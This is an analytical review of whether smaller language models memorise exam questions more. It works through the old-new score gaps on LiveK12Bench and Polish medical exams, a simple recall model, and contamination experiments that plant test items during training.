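Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) address some of these problems in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, a text-only study of 21 language models. These include three Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion, 35 billion (3 billion active) and 122 billion (10 billion active) parameters. The exams include the LEK and the LDEK, which medical and dental graduates take at the end of their studies. Lasik and colleagues compared scores over time on the official English versions, up to the 2026 exams.

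Scores did not visibly decline on recent exams. In several cases, scores on the 2025 papers were close to the average for 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 scores did not stand out either. The spring 2024 papers were already newer than most of the models' training data, so if the models had depended strongly on memorised answers, their scores should have dropped from about that point.

The smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 78.5 per cent on the English LEK and 56.9 on the English LDEK, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The 122B model scored 87.5 and 68.7. Memorised answers could therefore have produced a noticeable gap in either model. But Lasik and colleagues present the yearly results as graphs, and each exam has about 200 questions, so a difference of a few points between small and large models would be hard to see.

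They also tried to measure contamination directly with a quiz in which the model has to pick out the original exam question from several reworded versions. Doing this more often than expected suggests that the model saw the question in training. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated contamination was 8.6 to 9.5 per cent for the 2015 exams and 9.6 to 10.5 per cent for the 2026 exams. According to Lasik and colleagues, the 2026 questions could not have leaked, so something besides exposure evidently affects the quiz results. Two Polish models with 11 and 12 billion parameters had the highest estimates for 2015 and 2020, but their estimates for 2026 were also high. The quiz therefore provides no good evidence that smaller models have memorised more.

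A web search gave clearer evidence of what models could have learned. Lasik and colleagues searched for 194 questions from the autumn 2023 LEK and used a language model to check the best result for each. In 169 cases the page contained the same question or an equivalent one, but only 36 of those pages also gave the correct answer. Many of the others were paid study sites that hide the answer. For the PES exam, which doctors take after specialist training, none of the top results contained a question together with its answer.

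This may partly explain why scores did not visibly drop on the newer medical papers. A model that has seen only the question still has to work out the answer, so exposure alone would raise its score only slightly. Lasik and colleagues add that LEK questions sometimes return in the same or a similar form in later years, which would also narrow the score gap between older and newer papers.

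## Why might a smaller model gain more from questions it has seen?

A small model can have a larger old-new gap than a large one without having memorised more. Wang and colleagues mention only memorisation as the reason for Qwen3-VL-8B's large gap, but remembered answers also help a weaker model on more questions, because it would otherwise get more of them wrong. Small models may get more training on exam questions, more practice with the exam format or more data in the language of the exam. They may also handle unfamiliar wording less well.

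### Remembered answers help only where the model would have failed

Suppose a model can solve a share c of the questions on a paper without having seen them. Its score on a new paper is then c. On an equally hard old paper it solves the same share, and it can also gain marks on the remaining questions, a share of 1 − c, by recalling the answers. If m is the chance that it recalls the answer to a question it can't solve, then:

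old score = c + (1 − c)m

old-new gap = (1 − c)m

Here is an invented example:

| | Can solve (c) | Recalls if it can't solve (m) | Newer papers | Older papers | Old-new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | 93 | +3 |
| Weaker model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The weaker model remembers fewer answers but has the larger gap. Suppose each model is as likely to recall the answer to a question it can solve as to one it can't. Out of 100 old questions, the stronger model recalls 30 answers, but it could have worked out 27 of them anyway, so only 3 add to its score. The weaker model recalls 20 answers, and 10 of them add to its score. Its gap would still be larger if it recalled only 7 answers, less than a quarter as many as the stronger model.

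The phrase "rely more heavily on memorization" is therefore ambiguous. The weaker model gets a sixth of its marks on the older papers from recall, compared with about 3 per cent for the stronger model. It relies on recall more in that sense, even though it recalls fewer answers.

The formula is simplified: it treats every answer as right or wrong and assumes that recall never replaces a correct solution with a wrong one. LiveK12Bench's exam score also deducts marks for reasoning errors, so a remembered solution could help even on a question the model would have answered correctly anyway.

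The value of m also depends on which questions each model fails. The stronger model's failures are likely to be the hardest problems on the paper, with long answers that are difficult to recall. The weaker model also fails on many standard questions, which may appear in several question banks. Its m could therefore be higher even if both models remembered what they had seen equally well.

If this explanation is right, a model's extra marks on old papers should come from questions it can't otherwise solve. Researchers could test this by writing an equivalent new version of each old question and noting which new versions each model fails. Where both models fail the new version, the small model should gain no more from the original than the large one does. Overall scores can't show this, because if the older paper were simply easier, models could also solve some of the questions they otherwise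 couldn't, and the gap would follow the same formula without any recall.

### Training on exam questions and on larger models' answers

A small model could also have a high m because of what it learns after pre-training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a distillation stage for improving "lightweight models", which presumably include the 8B version. The small model first trains on answers written by larger teacher models. It then writes its own answers, and training moves the probability it gives each token closer to the teacher's. Either step could pass on an exam answer that a teacher has memorised.

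Reinforcement learning may also give smaller models more practice on the same questions. The Qwen team assembled about 30,000 tasks for this stage, leaving out any that an early version of its 235B model failed in all 16 attempts. For each model, it then removed tasks the model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. A weaker model reaches that level on fewer tasks, so more should remain for its training. The model can't yet answer these additional tasks reliably, and a memorised answer helps most on such tasks. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter model from Tencent, describes a similar filter that removes questions the model answers correctly in all eight attempts.

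Models can train on a lot of data after pre-training. StepFun fine-tuned its 10-billion-parameter model on about 226 billion tokens, almost a fifth of the 1.2 trillion in its multimodal pre-training. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, the team also weighted the data so that the model saw some subject areas more times than others. This repetition would give the model more chances to memorise any exam questions in the areas it saw more often.

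*OmniThoughtVis* (2026) trained the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL on worked solutions from a larger, stronger model. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams, the 2B model's score rose from 34.1 to 43.0 and the 4B model's rose by 16.8 points. On some tests, extra training can make up for having half as many parameters. The trained 4B model scored 60.3 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, slightly above the original 8B model's 60.0.

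These gains don't show that the models memorised test questions, because the worked solutions may have taught them general methods. In that case, their scores should rise on old and new papers alike. The 4B model gained almost twice as much on MathVerse as the 2B model, so the smallest model doesn't always benefit most.

Some developers train directly on exam material. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a language model for India's competitive science exams, which the tutoring company PhysicsWallah built from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model has 20 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active at a time, and the company trained it by reinforcement learning on its own question banks. If those banks include past papers, as seems likely for an exam-tutoring company, a gap between the model's scores on old and new questions could come from the company's choice of data and have little to do with the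 model's size.

Alibaba released Qwen3, the language model that Qwen3-VL-8B is built on, in April 2025, before the June exams, and released the first Qwen3-VL models in September. If the 8B model memorised questions from the June papers, it must have learned them during multimodal training or afterwards, unless the papers reused older questions.

The Qwen models may have seen test questions during training. The Qwen team describes filtering its training data for quality, correctness and difficulty, but doesn't mention checking for overlap with test questions. Even such a check would cover only known benchmarks.

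The Qwen team used only text for distillation, so that stage could easily have taught the 8B model the answer to a question without a picture, but not to connect a picture with its answer. If distillation caused the model's large gap, the gap should be wider on text-only questions than on illustrated ones.

Wang and colleagues don't report the two types separately for the older papers, but we can compare them roughly by subject. About 80 per cent of LiveK12Bench's mathematics questions have no picture, compared with 16 per cent in physics, and Qwen3-VL-8B's gap is nearly twice as large in mathematics as in physics. This is weak evidence, since all five models had their largest gap in mathematics and the subjects differ in many other ways.

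Comparing model families could also help test whether extra distillation causes small models' larger gaps. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a single training recipe for models with 1 to 241 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data include a large reasoning model's solutions to mathematics and science questions, but the recipe has no separate distillation stage for the small versions. If extra distillation is the cause, the difference in gaps between small and large models should be greater in Qwen3-VL than in InternVL3.5. The contrast would be less clear, however, because most InternVL3.5 models start from Qwen3 language models, and the Qwen team had already used the same kind of distillation in training those.

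The most direct test would compare saved copies of one small model from before and after each training stage. If the gap between scores on old and new questions appeared only after distillation or reinforcement learning, that stage would be the likely cause. Outsiders often can't run this test because they don't have the developers' saved copies.

### Practice with the exam format

Developers can also train a model for the kind of task a test sets without showing it any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and distinguishes it from contamination. For example, a developer may add questions and answers to the pre-training data, or choose pre-training data by how much it raises test scores.

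One study tested 56 text-only base models, which developers had not yet fine-tuned, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. For the same amount of pre-training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models.

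Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then adjusted for differences in earlier training on similar tasks by giving every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models' lead was only half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. Most of their original advantage seems to have come from the earlier training on similar tasks.

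To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of some older models on the same practice data, excluding models with less pre-training computation than the smallest newer model. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both the copies and the originals received the full additional training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

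An experiment with ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also makes memorised questions an unlikely cause. Researchers usually run both tests by measuring the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to choose one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same both times, so the newer models' advantage depended on the format.

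Practice with a format can make a small model look much more capable. Without the additional training, older models below roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters, scored close to chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise above chance at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which has one-seventeenth as many parameters. A small model's low score may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions.

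If both papers use the same format, though, format practice does not explain a larger old-new gap. It raises c on both papers, which leaves fewer questions for recall to help with. In the invented example, if practice raised the weaker model's c from 0.5 to 0.7 and m stayed at 0.2, its gap would shrink from 10 points to 6. Practice would widen the gap only if it resembled the older papers more than the newer ones.

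Youtu-VL's training data show how format practice can come close to contamination. The team printed questions onto images to imitate photographs of exam papers, which should help with a photographed exam from any year. It also trained a model to write new questions from a picture and an answer. If the picture and answer came from a real exam, the new question could be very similar to the original and help mainly on that exam.

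The adjustment from the text-only study could also work for exam papers. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B on the same large set of other exam questions and test both on the June 2025 and March 2026 papers. If the 8B model's gap was larger than the 32B model's before this training but not afterwards, unequal practice with the format would be a likely reason. If it stayed larger, that would be a poor explanation. Researchers would need the developers' help to run the same test on closed models, since it requires changing a model's parameters.

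### The developer's language and data

Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 have the two largest mean gaps in LiveK12Bench, at 7.0 and 4.9 points. The exams are Chinese, and both models come from Chinese developers, who may have collected more Chinese exam material than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI did. That would give their models a higher m regardless of size.

Chinese developers collect a lot of Chinese web material. StepFun's web crawler targets the "domestic internet", and the team used search engines such as Baidu to find images on particular subjects. The Qwen team gathered illustrated documents from recent Chinese and English websites. How much Chinese exam material the American developers used is unknown.

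Differences between developers can explain why Kimi K2.5 has the second-largest gap, whereas small size can't, because the model has about a trillion parameters. But its gap is only 0.2 points larger than GPT-5's, and if the five models were ranked at random, any particular two would have a one-in-ten chance of taking the top two places. The ranking is a reason to investigate the developers' data, but it isn't strong evidence that the data caused the gaps.

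The results from India's engineering entrance exam fit this explanation fairly well. The largest gaps, from 3.8 to 8.1 points, were in models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The Chinese model Qwen3-VL-235B had almost no gap, although it scored well above guessing. The exam was in English and Hindi, so Chinese developers may have had less of the older material. But Google's Gemma 3 27B also had no positive gap, and Qwen3-VL-235B may have trained on the 2025 paper, which would have hidden a gap.

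Researchers could separate the effects of language and size by testing models of similar size from Chinese and other developers on old and new exam papers from several countries. If the developers' data matter most, Chinese models should have larger gaps between old and new scores on Chinese papers but not on, say, Polish ones. If size matters most, small models should have larger gaps on every country's papers, regardless of developer. The older papers would have to predate every model's training cutoff.

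Translating the Chinese exam papers into English would be a less reliable test. A model that had memorised only the Chinese text might lose its advantage on the older questions. But the Qwen team translated training exercises both ways between Chinese and English, so its models could have seen the same question in either language.

### Unfamiliar wording

Small models may also do worse on newer papers because they have more trouble with unfamiliar wording. A new exam might set a standard physics problem in an unusual context, and a large model might recognise the method where a small one doesn't. The small model's c would then be lower on the newer paper. If it could solve 57 per cent of the older questions but only 50 per cent of the newer ones, it would have a 7-point gap without recalling any answers.

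Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Sci-Rho*. They wrote 606 templates for illustrated science and mathematics problems in each of seven languages, generated several variations from each template, and tested 17 multimodal models on them. The share of templates on which a model got every variation right was noticeably lower than its average accuracy, so small changes to a problem often led to a wrong answer. Smaller models' scores also fell noticeably in some languages, while those of larger and closed models remained stable.

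The drop across languages shows that a small model's ability to solve a problem can depend on how the problem is expressed. However, Azmi and colleagues did not compare exam years, and LiveK12Bench's older and newer papers are both in Chinese. The usual wording of school exams probably doesn't change much in nine months. Unfamiliar wording more plausibly explains the decline that Zhou and colleagues found over about ten years of Chinese exams.

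Rewording questions from both June 2025 and March 2026 would help to separate this explanation from recall. No model released before March 2026 can have memorised that month's papers, so a drop in score from rewording those questions would mostly reflect trouble with the new wording. A clearly larger drop on the June 2025 questions would suggest that the small model had recalled the originals, while a similar drop would give little sign of recall.

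## Do smaller models memorise less than larger ones?

Smaller models usually memorise less. When researchers plant the same test questions in the training data of small and large language models, the larger models tend to memorise more of them, especially if each question appears only a few times. This counts against the simplest reading of the claim about Qwen3-VL-8B, that small models store more exam answers. Small models could still show a larger old-new gap, because in one experiment the smallest model gained the most marks from questions repeated many times in its training data.

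Researchers have measured memorisation by how much training text a model can reproduce, how much its score rises on questions it has seen, and how much better it does on an old test than on a matched new one. A model can show more memorisation on one measure and less on another. The experiments below all use text-only models, most of them much smaller than the ones in LiveK12Bench.

### Reproducing training text

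*Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) reports a general finding that the capacity to memorise grows with the number of parameters. It describes a study by Carlini and colleagues that used a common test, giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the exact original words. Larger models reproduced more text, and models of any size reproduced more of the passages that appeared many times in the data.

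When a finished model reproduces a sentence, it is hard to tell whether the model saw the sentence often in training or the sentence is just easy to predict. To separate the two, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained their own models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and questions from standard tests into some of the training data, and chose at random how often each item would appear, from never to 256 times.

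Among the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model showed more memorisation than the 1B model on every task at the same number of copies. Its memorisation also became measurable with fewer copies. Most of the test questions were scored by accuracy, so part of the 8B model's lead on those may come from ability. Ability can't explain a lead on the invented biographies, because they contain random details such as email addresses and ID codes.

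Models cannot always use a question they have memorised when it appears in a different form. Wei and colleagues planted some multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, in the training data, then tested the models on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. In another run, models trained on reworded versions of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. A model may therefore gain little on an exam if its training data contain only reworded or translated copies of the questions.

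### How much a score rises after exposure

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) give the clearest figures on size in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained four models on web text and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice tests 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla ratio), a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the gain over unseen questions in brackets.

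| Parameters | Unseen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 (+5.9) | 56.9 (+14.7) | 80.7 (+38.5) | 96.5 (+54.2) |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 (+11.0) | 69.9 (+25.2) | 89.2 (+44.5) | 95.5 (+50.8) |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 (+15.6) | 81.3 (+32.1) | 93.0 (+43.8) | 96.1 (+46.9) |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 (+15.5) | 82.3 (+30.3) | 91.9 (+39.8) | 95.4 (+43.3) |

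After four copies, the largest model had gained more than two and a half times as much as the smallest. After 144 copies, the smallest model had gained 11 points more than the largest, because it had started from the lowest score and all four models were now answering about 95 or 96 per cent of the planted questions correctly. At that level, a better memory could no longer add much.

The larger models did better at low doses even though they had trained on more text, so four copies made up a smaller share of their data. When Bordt and colleagues trained every size on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the 124-million-parameter model's accuracy by 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model's by 20.

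Among models closer in size to those of interest here, the larger one also gained more from seeing test items in training. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens and planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of 2023 translation test items in the training data. They scored translations with BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. When the planted items included both the original sentence and its translation, scores rose by up to about 9 points for the 1B model and up to 30 for the 8B model. On average, the 8B model's rise was 2.5 times as large.

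Kocyigit and colleagues then ran the models on translation tests from 2024, which they had not planted. On average, scores improved by up to 26 BLEU points more on the planted tests than on the new ones, so most of the largest gains did not come from better translation. Planting only the original sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. The same may be true of exam questions that circulate without their answers, as many of the Polish medical questions do.

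Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, went further and deliberately trained a family of French-English models on the test sets of popular benchmarks. The family has versions with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey and colleagues added the test sets in a late stage of training and called the result "Garlic"; the "Pepper" versions had no test sets added. These are the scores of both when the models saw five worked examples before each question:

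| Test | Parameters | Pepper | Garlic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5B | 38.8 | 39.1 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 54.9 | 59.2 | +4.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24B | 55.9 | 70.9 | +15.0 |
| MMLU | 8B | 52.0 | 64.9 | +12.8 |
| MMLU | 24B | 52.2 | 79.8 | +27.5 |

The 8B and 24B models are useful to compare because their Pepper versions score almost the same on both tests, leaving them similar room to improve. Yet the 24B model gained more than three times as much on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, and more than twice as much on MMLU. This shows an effect of size only if both models were trained on the test sets about equally often. Godey and colleagues tried several levels of exposure to the test sets on the 8B model, and its scores rose with exposure, so greater exposure for the 24B model would exaggerate the difference.

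Some of the gain in such experiments evidently comes from practice or knowledge that carries over from one test to another, rather than from recall. With test sets making up 8 per cent of the training mixture, the 8B Garlic model scored 55.2 per cent on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that Godey and colleagues had left out of the training data, compared with 39.4 per cent for the Pepper version.

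### Problems that need a full written solution

Most of these tests ask a model to choose among short answers, but many exam questions require a worked solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied such questions using MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters and added up to 3,162 copies of all 5,000 test problems and their solutions to the training data.

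Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near their maximum. Larger models benefited more at any number of copies, measured by their prediction error on the test solutions, even though the copies made up a much smaller share of their training data. 100 copies come to about 140 million tokens, which is roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2 per cent of the largest model's.

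These models are too small to solve competition problems on their own. When the problems were reworded or given new numbers, accuracy was between 0 and 0.04 per cent, regardless of model size or how many copies the model had seen. All the models therefore had almost the same room to improve, yet the larger ones improved more. The near-zero scores also show that the gains came entirely from recall, which would be harder to establish if the models could do some of the mathematics.

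Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones, because a single wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. For the largest model with 316 planted copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. A model would therefore need to memorise the solution to a 20-point exam question much more strongly than the letter of a multiple-choice answer to reproduce it.

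### Forgetting during later training

A model can also lose what it once memorised. Bordt and colleagues planted 12 copies of each question in the training data of the 124-million-parameter model. The gain from these copies was 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but indistinguishable from zero after training on 15 times that amount. In another run, they planted the questions early in training, and the effect disappeared after five further Chinchilla amounts of clean text, even for questions repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this test and found less forgetting, and the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant.

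Smaller models may forget faster. Bordt and colleagues showed test questions four times to partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. This raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points on average, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87 per cent of the increase. The 1B model forgot about six times as quickly per step. Its forgetting curve nearly matched the 7B model's when stretched by a factor of 5.9, the ratio between the models' sizes.

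Schaeffer and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern among their much smaller models, where the larger ones lost their advantage more readily with extra training. But the two findings are compatible, because Schaeffer and colleagues gave the larger models more extra text, in proportion to their size.

This matters for Qwen3-VL-8B because its developer trained it on far more text per parameter than any of these experiments used. Godey and colleagues list 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3's 8B base model, or about 4,500 per parameter, which is 225 times the Chinchilla ratio. They list the same total for the 1.7B model. If the larger Qwen3 models also trained on that text, the smaller ones had more opportunity, relative to their size, to forget a question.

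Models are less likely to forget questions they see late in training. Wei and colleagues found that by the end of training, a 1B model had forgotten material from the first quarter, but it remembered more than usual if all of the material came in the last quarter. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that late exposure had a larger lasting effect than early exposure, although spreading the copies throughout training had the largest effect. Any questions from June 2025 that Qwen3-VL-8B saw would have come after its text pre-training, when less training remained to erase them. A small model could therefore remember recent exams better than old web pages, but a larger version trained on the same late data would have the same advantage.

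Accidental contamination may have no visible effect on the scores of either smaller or larger models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) examined two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It used a method from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) that flags test items overlapping with the training data and estimates how much they raise the score. Many items overlapped, but the estimated rise was virtually zero for both models. The overlap often involved only a publicly available passage, without the question and answer based on it.

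### Matched new tests and natural leaks

A third kind of evidence comes from new tests that researchers write to match old ones, and it is the kind most similar to the old-new gap in exam scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems that Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K in difficulty and style. Several families of open models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading closed models showed little or no drop.

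This result gives less support to the claim about smaller models than it first appears to. Within the families that did worse, the drop appeared at almost every size, which points to the developers' choice of data more than to size. The leading models also answered nearly all the old problems correctly, so recall could have raised their scores only slightly. GSM1k therefore shows that a weaker model can have a larger gap, but not that it has memorised more.

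Comparing whichever models are available can give misleading results. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried to measure contamination by comparing models with training cutoffs before a test's release to models with later cutoffs. Only a handful of its 69 models were in the first group, and all of them were old and weak. The estimated effect on GSM8K was positive under one way of averaging the questions and negative under another. The estimate was stable only for a test released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where the two groups overlapped in ability. LiveK12Bench's comparison has a similar problem, because its only small model is also its weakest.

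Godey and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 for natural leaks. They found exact matches for 24 per cent of MMLU's questions, compared with 1 per cent in the data for the first OLMo. All ten models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored higher on the matched questions than on the others, by 3.8 to 8.5 points overall.

This is weak evidence of memorisation. OLMo 2 7B is the model known to have trained on that text, yet its gap of 6.2 points was about the middle of the range. The matched questions may just be easier, as Godey and colleagues acknowledge, or the other models may have seen them too. Some matches are accidental, because generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appear all over the web. Since all the models are of similar size, the results can't show whether smaller ones benefit more.

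A second search gives slightly better evidence for one small model. In HellaSwag, models choose the right continuation of a text, and many of the texts come from the instruction site WikiHow. Godey and colleagues found exact matches in OLMo 2's training data for 19 per cent of the samples. OLMo 2's 1B model scored 4.3 points higher on the matched WikiHow questions than on WikiHow questions overall. The difference was between 0.5 and 2.6 points for the seven other models, which have roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. If the matched questions are equally easy for all of them, leakage gave OLMo 2 an extra 2 to 4 points, about the size of the differences between models in LiveK12Bench. The benefit could be larger if the other models also trained on WikiHow pages.

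### Can a small model answer without a stored match?

A model that memorises little may still rely heavily on what it has memorised if it has few other abilities. Hartill and colleagues tested this with BART, an older and much smaller language model. They cite earlier work by Lewis and colleagues in which BART did poorly on factual questions that had no match in its training data. A small model seems to rely on what it has seen in training to answer such questions.

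Hartill and colleagues asked whether the same was true of questions that come with a passage to reason about. They trained two versions of the model on the same question-answering data and gave one of them extra exercises in simple numerical reasoning. They then compared the two on test questions that had no close match in the training data, in either wording or answer. The version with the extra exercises did 9.0 per cent better on DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, and 25.7 per cent better on ROPES, which asks about cause and effect in a described situation, so it had learned something it could apply to new questions.

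The study has no larger model for comparison, so it can't show that small models rely on memorisation more than large ones do. It suggests that the answer depends on the subject. All five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, had their largest gap in mathematics. If Qwen3-VL-8B relied on recall mainly for facts, its largest gap should have been in a subject such as biology.

### How a small model can remember less and gain more

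The old-new gap is (1 − c)m. As models grow, m tends to rise because larger models recall more answers, while 1 − c tends to fall because there are fewer questions on which recall can help. Which change affects the gap more depends on how often the models have seen the questions.

Bordt and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate both factors. The smallest model got 57.8 per cent of unseen questions wrong and the largest 47.9 per cent, so the smallest had about a fifth more room to improve. Dividing each gain by that room gives an approximate chance of recall:

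| | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 10% | 25% | 67% | 94% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 32% | 63% | 83% | 90% |

With four copies, the larger model was about three times as likely to recall an answer, which easily outweighed the smaller model's greater room to improve. With 144 copies, both models recalled nearly everything, so the difference in room to improve decided the result. The percentages are rough because they count lucky guesses on unseen questions as solved.

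Room to improve would matter more in a real exam, because the models differ more in ability. Bordt and colleagues' largest and smallest models were only 10 points apart on unseen questions. If a small model scores 60 on a new paper and a large one scores 90, the small model has four times as much room to improve, so it will have the larger gap unless the large model is more than four times as likely to recall the answers. Of the experiments that planted test questions, only Godey and colleagues' compared an 8B model with a larger one. The 24B model's largest advantage was on ARC-Challenge, where it gained about 3.4 times as much as the 8B model from nearly the same starting score. That is less than the fourfold difference needed in the example, and part of the advantage may be due to the 24B model's heavier dose of planted questions.

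Kocyigit and colleagues found a related pattern with size held constant. If a model had been trained on enough of a language to translate it at all, planted items raised its scores more for language pairs in which it had started out worse. Planting had no measurable effect in languages almost absent from the training data. So contamination helps more where a model starts out weak, but only if the model has enough ability to make use of the planted items.

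Qwen3-VL-8B could therefore have the largest gap in LiveK12Bench and still have memorised fewer of the June 2025 questions than the larger models. Its training data could also have contained more copies of those questions, and the number of copies had a stronger effect than model size in several of these experiments. In Bordt and colleagues' table, the smallest model gained more from 32 copies than the largest did from 12.

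An experiment with Qwen3-VL could test whether these results carry over to exams with pictures. Researchers could take the May 2026 questions from LiveK12Bench, which neither the 8B nor the 32B version can have seen in their new form, and add half of them to a larger training set in 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies. Both versions would train on the same mixture, and the unused half would measure how well each performs without exposure. Based on the text-only results, the 32B version should recall more when questions are repeated only a few times. If the 8B version recalled more even after allowing for its lower starting score, that would support the idea that smaller multimodal models rely more on memory because of their size.

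## Were the older papers simply easier?

Easier papers could explain more than half of the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on the older and newer papers, and perhaps all of it. Of the five models with LiveK12Bench scores on both sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have training cutoffs before June 2025, so the June 2025 papers should have been as new to them as the March 2026 ones. Both still scored higher on the June papers, by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively, so those papers were probably easier in some way.

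### What can change between two sets of papers

Wang and colleagues matched the two sets by subject and by the share of illustrated questions, but one set is from March and the other from June. China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, takes place in early June, and final-year pupils sit mock exams in the spring. The June set may therefore contain real gaokao papers and end-of-year tests, while the March set may consist mostly of mocks, which local examiners can make easier or harder than the real exam. Younger pupils' tests also follow the syllabus, so they cover different topics in March and June. Wang and colleagues don't report the provinces, year groups or types of exam in either set, but they label their questions with 2,725 knowledge points, which would let them compare the topics.

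The mix of question types can change too. Mukherjee and Ghosh found that questions with several correct options made up 44 per cent of India's JEE Advanced exam in 2019 but 12 per cent in 2023. About 70 per cent of the 2026 questions in LiveK12Bench are multiple-choice, 8 per cent are fill-in-the-blank and 23 per cent need a longer written answer. Wang and colleagues don't give the mix for June 2025. If that set had a larger share of multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses would raise every model's score, and weaker models would gain most because they have to guess more often.

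Diagrams make questions harder for most models. On the Polish exams that Ciesiółka and Graliński collected, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 70.0 per cent of text-only questions correctly and 59.1 per cent of questions with a picture or table. The 7B version scored 52.2 and 44.7 per cent. If the share of illustrated questions rose by ten percentage points, the larger model's score would fall by about 1.1 points and the smaller one's by about 0.7. LiveK12Bench avoids this effect by matching the share of illustrated questions across sets, though the diagrams in one set could still be harder to read.

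Poor scans can have a much larger effect, and not all models are affected equally. Mukherjee and Ghosh converted the 2025 Indian questions to text with two different recognition systems. GPT-5 scored 61.0 per cent on the better text and 27.4 per cent on the worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 11.6 per cent on both, which is close to guessing. LiveK12Bench also relies on text recognition, but people checked the results against the original papers, so a large effect there is unlikely.

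### Which models could have seen the June papers?

Mukherjee and Ghosh list GPT-5's cutoff as September 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* documentation page gives the exact date as 30 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives January 2025. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.6's training data run to August 2025, late enough to include the June papers.

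The developers of the two open models do not appear to have published cutoffs, as neither Qwen's page for the 8B model nor Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page seems to give one. ApX's *Kimi K2.5*, an unofficial directory entry, lists October 2025.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Mean old-new gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | +3.0 |
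| Kimi K2.5 | none found | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none found | +7.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the only one of the five models with a stated cutoff after the June exams, yet it has the smallest gap. If memorised June questions were the main cause of the gaps, its gap should be larger than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both sets count as future exams for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so Wang and colleagues' argument for contamination doesn't apply to them.

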